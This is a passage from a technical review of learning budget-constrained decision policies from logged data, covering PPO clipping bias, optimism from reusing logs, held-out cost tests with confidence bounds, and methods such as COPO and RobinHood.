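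Many developers generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that if the old probability comes from the generating program, PPO can clip some tokens on the first update, when the ratios should all be one and clipping should have no effect. The bias does not necessarily fade later. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) found that the clipped part of the gradient tended to grow during training in experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model.

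None of these clipping results comes from training with a budget. Girgis and colleagues leave clipping out of their analysis, and Lamb and colleagues use the same clip width for every objective.

#### Discarding samples

Lamb and colleagues avoid both of GRPO's divisions, but they also discard some samples with negative advantages so that these make up at most a quarter of each batch. They acknowledge that their proof of an unbiased gradient does not cover this step. Discarding these samples could weaken the budget penalty, because overspending attempts often have negative advantages. The multipliers in Rate and Dual can rise to compensate, but only until they reach their caps.

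## Checking that the learned policy keeps to the budget

A developer who can sample new answers can count their tokens, but a firm that trains on a log has to estimate its new policy's spending from old records, often the same ones it trained on. That estimate can be unreliable even when the gradients are unbiased at every fixed θ and λ.

### Why reusing the log causes optimism

After the first gradient step, θ depends on the log. Let g be the true gradient of the penalised objective at the starting parameters θ₀, ĝ its unbiased estimate and α the step size, so that θ₁ = θ₀ + αĝ. Let L̂ be the estimate of L from the same rows. For a small step,

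L̂(θ₁) ≈ L̂(θ₀) + α ĝ·ĝ

L(θ₁) ≈ L(θ₀) + α g·ĝ

Since L̂(θ₀) is right on average, the average gap after the step is

E[L̂(θ₁) − L(θ₁)] ≈ α Σⱼ Var(ĝⱼ)

where j runs over the parameters. The gap is positive because the step follows the chance errors in the log as well as the true gradient. In the running example with λ = 0.1, α = 1 and 1,000 rows, it is only 0.00013, but every later step on the same log follows the same errors. The excess can come from overstated reward, understated cost or both.

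Choosing among saved policies can have a much larger effect. Suppose 20 candidates all cost exactly 0.6 and the firm has an independent cost estimate for each, with a standard error of 0.047. The lowest of the 20 estimates averages about 0.51, so the firm would think that policy was 0.09 under budget. Adding a 95 per cent confidence margin to each estimate doesn't solve the problem. If the true costs were just over 0.6, each upper bound would fall within the budget 5 per cent of the time, but at least one of the 20 would do so 64 per cent of the time. Estimates from the same log are correlated, which weakens the effect, but training considers far more than 20 policies.

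A policy can exceed the budget even when it is the only candidate. If training stops when the weighted cost estimate on 1,000 rows equals the budget of 0.6, the true cost is over budget in about half of logs. In about one in six logs, it exceeds 0.647, one standard error above the budget.

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, studied policies that treat a fixed share of people, those with the highest predicted benefit. In eight test settings with known treatment effects, doubly robust estimates on the training data overstated the policy's value by 6 to 39 per cent. The estimates showed no upward bias in three randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes.

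Cross-fitting the outcome model alone made the bias 16 to 36 per cent larger in all eight settings. The policy had picked people whose recorded outcomes were good partly by luck. An outcome model fitted on the same rows fits some of that luck, so its errors on those people are small. Cross-fitting leaves the luck in the errors, and the doubly robust correction adds it back to the estimate. Training the policy without the rows used to evaluate it cut the bias by 58 to 92 per cent. Seven of the eight settings used the same set of participants, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other populations. Every treatment had the same known cost, so only the reward was overestimated, but the same argument applies to costs that a firm has to estimate.

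### A held-out cost test

The remedy is to keep some rows away from training altogether:

1. set aside part of the log at random before any training or tuning;
2. train on the rest and settle on one policy;
3. estimate that policy's cost on the held-out rows;
4. add a margin to get an upper confidence bound, and accept the policy only if the bound is within the budget.

Once training has finished, the policy is fixed as far as the held-out rows are concerned, so the weighted estimate of its cost is unbiased under the usual conditions. With s for the standard deviation of the weighted costs and n for the number of held-out rows, the 95 per cent upper bound is

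Ĉ + 1.645 s/√n

Under the best policy in the example, a logged offer to type 1 has a weight of 5 and appears in a tenth of rows. An offer to type 2 has a weight of 0.4 and appears in a quarter of rows. The variance per row is therefore

0.1 × 5² + 0.25 × 0.4² − 0.6² = 2.18

so s is about 1.48. If the firm knows the price of an offer, it can average the policy's expected cost over customers, which is 1 for type 1 and 0.2 for type 2. Then s is only 0.4.

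| Held-out rows | Standard error | Margin | Highest estimate that passes | True cost that passes 95% of the time | Reward at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, weighted | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.433 |
| 10,000, weighted | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.460 |
| 10,000, known costs | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.467 |

The best policy passes the test only 5 per cent of the time, because its true cost equals the budget and the bound on that cost is usually above it. A policy with a true cost of 0.523 passes the 1,000-row test about half the time. To pass reliably, the firm has to aim for a still lower cost, and it gives up 37 purchases per 1,000 customers with 1,000 weighted rows, but only three with 10,000 rows and known costs. These figures assume that training hits its target exactly. If it may miss, the firm has to set the target even lower.

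#### Which bound to use

The factor of 1.645 assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, and this assumption can be badly wrong when weights are large. Suppose the logging policy made offers to only 0.2 per cent of type 1 customers, and the firm tests a policy that makes offers to everyone. In 37 per cent of logs with 1,000 held-out rows, no type 1 customer receives an offer. The upper bound is then about 0.55, so the policy passes even though its true cost is 1.

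Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption by using only the range of the weighted costs. Its margin at 95 per cent confidence is the range times √(ln 20 / (2n)). In the original example, where weighted costs run from 0 to 5, the margin is 0.19 with 1,000 rows and 0.06 with 10,000. These are about two and a half times the normal margins. With the very rare offers, the range is 500 and the margin with 1,000 rows is 19, so no policy could pass.

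#### Why a second cost model is not enough

The held-out estimate should use known costs, importance weights or a doubly robust correction. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that evaluating policies with an outcome model can produce large false gains even when training and evaluation use separate samples. In their simulated refugee-placement problem, no policy could beat random placement, but model-based evaluation still gave estimated employment gains of about 60 per cent, similar to the 22 to 75 per cent in the published studies. Of 55 recent papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, all but two relied on this kind of evaluation.

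Separate samples do not help because two models of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a cost model predicts 0.8 instead of 1 for the rare offers to type 1, whichever half of the log the firm fits it on. A policy that makes offers to all of type 1 and 40 per cent of type 2 then appears to spend 0.6 in both halves. Its true cost is 0.7, which a weighted estimate would match on average.

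#### When a policy fails

If a policy fails the test, the firm can keep its existing policy or collect more data. Retraining and testing again on the same rows brings back the problem of choosing among candidates. A firm that plans up to 20 tests can divide the 5 per cent error rate among them. With 1,000 rows, this raises the margin from 0.077 to 0.131, but it keeps the overall error rate at 5 per cent as long as the firm learns only whether each policy passed.

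Testing reward as well as cost also uses part of the allowed error rate. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) compares a lower bound on a new policy's reward with an upper bound on the current policy's reward. Each bound holds with probability 95 per cent, so both hold with probability at least 90 per cent. The algorithm never deployed a worse policy in the experiments, which suggests the bounds were more cautious than necessary.

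#### Using every row

A held-out sample leaves fewer rows for training. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to estimate the effect of the arm that looks best in an experiment, notes that splitting the data widens the confidence interval. Swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the results recovers some precision.

The equivalent for policies is to train five policies, each with a different fifth of the log left out, and to estimate each policy's cost on its left-out fifth. The average of these estimates is unbiased for the average cost of the five policies, but not for the cost of a sixth policy trained on the whole log. The estimate applies if the firm deploys all five and picks one at random for each customer. The usual standard error is only approximate, because each row is also in the training data of four of the policies.

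Jain and colleagues' correction for estimates made without splitting the sample also lets an analyst use the full sample to choose when to stop training the outcome model. But it requires a target policy fixed in advance, so it doesn't remove the optimistic bias that comes from training the policy on the same log.

### What caution costs in reward

The simplest precaution is to train with a lower budget, as the Starbucks study did. In the example with 1,000 rows, training with a budget of 0.523 instead of 0.6 reduces the share of logs that lead to overspending from about half to about 5 per cent, but it also lowers the reward from 0.47 to about 0.45. The right reduction is harder to calculate for a policy with thousands of parameters, which can fit chance errors more closely.

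Pessimistic methods raise the estimated cost of actions that have little data. In the example where a voucher costs 2 if redeemed, which happens half the time, a log of 1,000 rows has about 100 vouchers for type 1 and 250 for type 2. The 95 per cent upper bounds on the cost per voucher are then about 1.16 for type 1 and 1.10 for type 2. A policy trained on these bounds sends vouchers to all of type 1 and 3 per cent of type 2, which gives a reward of 0.45. If the log had only ten type 1 vouchers, the type 1 bound would rise to 1.52 and the reward would fall to 0.41.

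A method can also be pessimistic about actions missing from the log. According to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023), CPQ assigns high costs to these actions and improves the policy using only actions that seem safe.

#### Staying close to the logging policy

TREBI, which the same paper introduces, limits the KL divergence of the planned episodes' distribution from the logged one to ε. Subject to that limit, the ideal solution gives zero probability to every episode that exceeds the budget and more probability to high-reward episodes among the rest. Such a solution exists if at least a fraction e^(−ε) of the logged episodes are within the budget. If only one in 20 is, ε must be at least about 3.

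In theory, this enforces the budget in every episode, which is stricter than enforcing it on average. However, a planner cannot control random events, and Lin, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is exact only in a deterministic environment.

Staying close to the logging policy also reduces the margin in a held-out test, because the weights vary less, but the reduction may not be worth the lost reward. In the example, suppose the firm uses the best policy for 59 per cent of customers and the logging policy for the rest. This mixture passes the 1,000-row test about 95 per cent of the time and earns 0.416. Lowering the training budget instead gives the same chance of passing and earns 0.433, because it removes the least valuable offers first.

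Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, train the new policy to account for a later test of whether it earns significantly more than the logging policy. The policy with the best chance of passing makes small changes to the logging policy wherever the expected gain is positive. Raising expected reward above that policy's level lowers the expected test score. A policy that simply maximises expected reward can score much lower, and under unusual conditions its score can fall towards zero as the sample grows. A version for budgets would also have to account for uncertainty in cost.

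### From point estimates to safety tests

In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proposed an early method for learning sequential decisions from logged data under several constraints. In each round, the method trains a policy for the current multipliers, estimates the policy's costs by repeated regression and updates the multipliers. It returns an equally weighted mixture of the policies from all rounds.

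They tested it on two simulated tasks:

- On FrozenLake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes, they used 5,000 logged episodes and limited the probability of falling into a hole to 0.1, about three-quarters of the logging policy's rate. The learned policy always met the limit and did as well on the main goal as a policy trained online without a limit.
- On a car-racing task, they used about 94,000 logged steps and limited braking and distance from the lane centre to three-quarters of an unconstrained driver's levels. Early mixtures braked too much, but the final one met both limits.

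The simulator confirmed these results, but a firm with only a log would have to rely on the regression estimates, which are direct-method estimates from the training data and have no confidence bound. Le and colleagues also suggest that a user who wants a single policy can pick the best one according to the existing estimates, which is the same kind of choice as in the example with 20 candidates.

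The theorem bounds the overspend by an estimation error plus 2(V̄ + ω)/M, where M is the ceiling on the multipliers, ω is the stopping tolerance, and V̄ is the largest main cost per step plus M times the largest constraint cost per step. As printed, the second term never falls below twice the largest constraint cost, however high M is. On FrozenLake, that minimum is 2, so the bound is useless for a probability, which can't exceed 1. The usual argument for such a bound gives (the range of the main objective + ω)/M, which shrinks as M rises.

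#### A bound inside training

In *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022) object that a point estimate from one small dataset might not reflect the true cost. Their method, COPO, first finds a policy with high reward, then moves to the nearest policy whose cost is within the budget. They also derive an upper confidence bound for the cost plus the distance between the two policies.

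COPO and the older method of Le and colleagues both met every budget in a test on a 5 × 5 grid. The test used 1,000 logged episodes from a random policy, five budgets and 100 trials per budget. COPO's average reward per step was 0.897, against 0.821 for the older method. Its cost also varied less on average, with a spread of 0.0175 against 0.0375, though it varied more at one of the five budgets.

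Polosky and colleagues define the spread as twice the standard error. If they calculated that error over the 100 trials, the standard deviation between trials is five times the spread, or about 0.19 for the older method. Many trials could therefore exceed the budget even when the mean is within it. On a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, the two methods earned similar rewards, but the older one had a 10.4 per cent higher cost.

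The published COPO algorithm uses the plain cost estimate, and the confidence bound is a separate optimisation. The experiments therefore support COPO's method of finding a policy but do not appear to test its bound.

#### A separate safety test

RobinHood, from *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019), comes closest to the held-out procedure above. Its constraint is a fairness measure, but the same test would work for a budget. In the experiments, RobinHood used 40 per cent of its training data to choose a candidate policy and the rest for a safety test. While choosing, it predicted the test result using a confidence interval twice as wide as the test's, so that the candidate had a good chance of passing. If the candidate failed, RobinHood returned no policy. Metevier and colleagues prove that the probability of returning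 an unfair policy is at most a level set by the user.

The reward lost to the confidence test depends heavily on the amount of data. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, RobinHood did worse than random guessing on the drug data, which had only 1,876 records. On the income data, with 48,759 records, its reward was 0.757, compared with 0.801 for GC-PG, which has no confidence test. The test may not explain the whole gap, because RobinHood searches for policies without using gradients, which becomes difficult with many parameters.

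### Signs of failure and how to check them

| What went wrong | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training fitted chance errors in the log | The cost is at the budget on training rows and above it on held-out rows | Estimate the same policy's cost on both sets |
| The cost model is too low for some actions | Weighted prediction errors do not average zero | Average them on held-out rows, by group |
| The log lacks actions that the policy takes | The average importance weight is well below one | Average the weights for each group |
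| The recorded propensities are wrong | Rows with an offer propensity of 0.2 do not contain offers a fifth of the time | Compare recorded and actual frequencies |
| The multiplier was still moving | Costs jump between the last few saved policies | Test the exact policy or mixture that the firm will deploy |
| Too many policies took the same test | One policy passes after many failures | Count the tests and widen the margin, or use new rows |
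| Censoring hides some costs | Older records show higher costs once complete | Recalculate costs when the records are complete |
| Customers changed, or an unrecorded fact affected the log | Live spending differs from the estimate | Run a small randomised trial |

Errors in the propensities are a particular concern when the firm had to estimate them. When Li replaced exact propensities with estimates, the share of test settings in which importance-weighted estimates were off by more than 10 per cent rose from 6 per cent to between 37 and 63 per cent. The accuracy of doubly robust estimates barely changed.

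A live trial is the only check in the table that can detect whether customers have changed since the log ended. It also needs far fewer observations than a weighted estimate. In the example, a trial of the best policy on 1,000 customers estimates its cost with a standard error of about 0.015, the same as that of an importance-weighted estimate from 10,000 logged rows.
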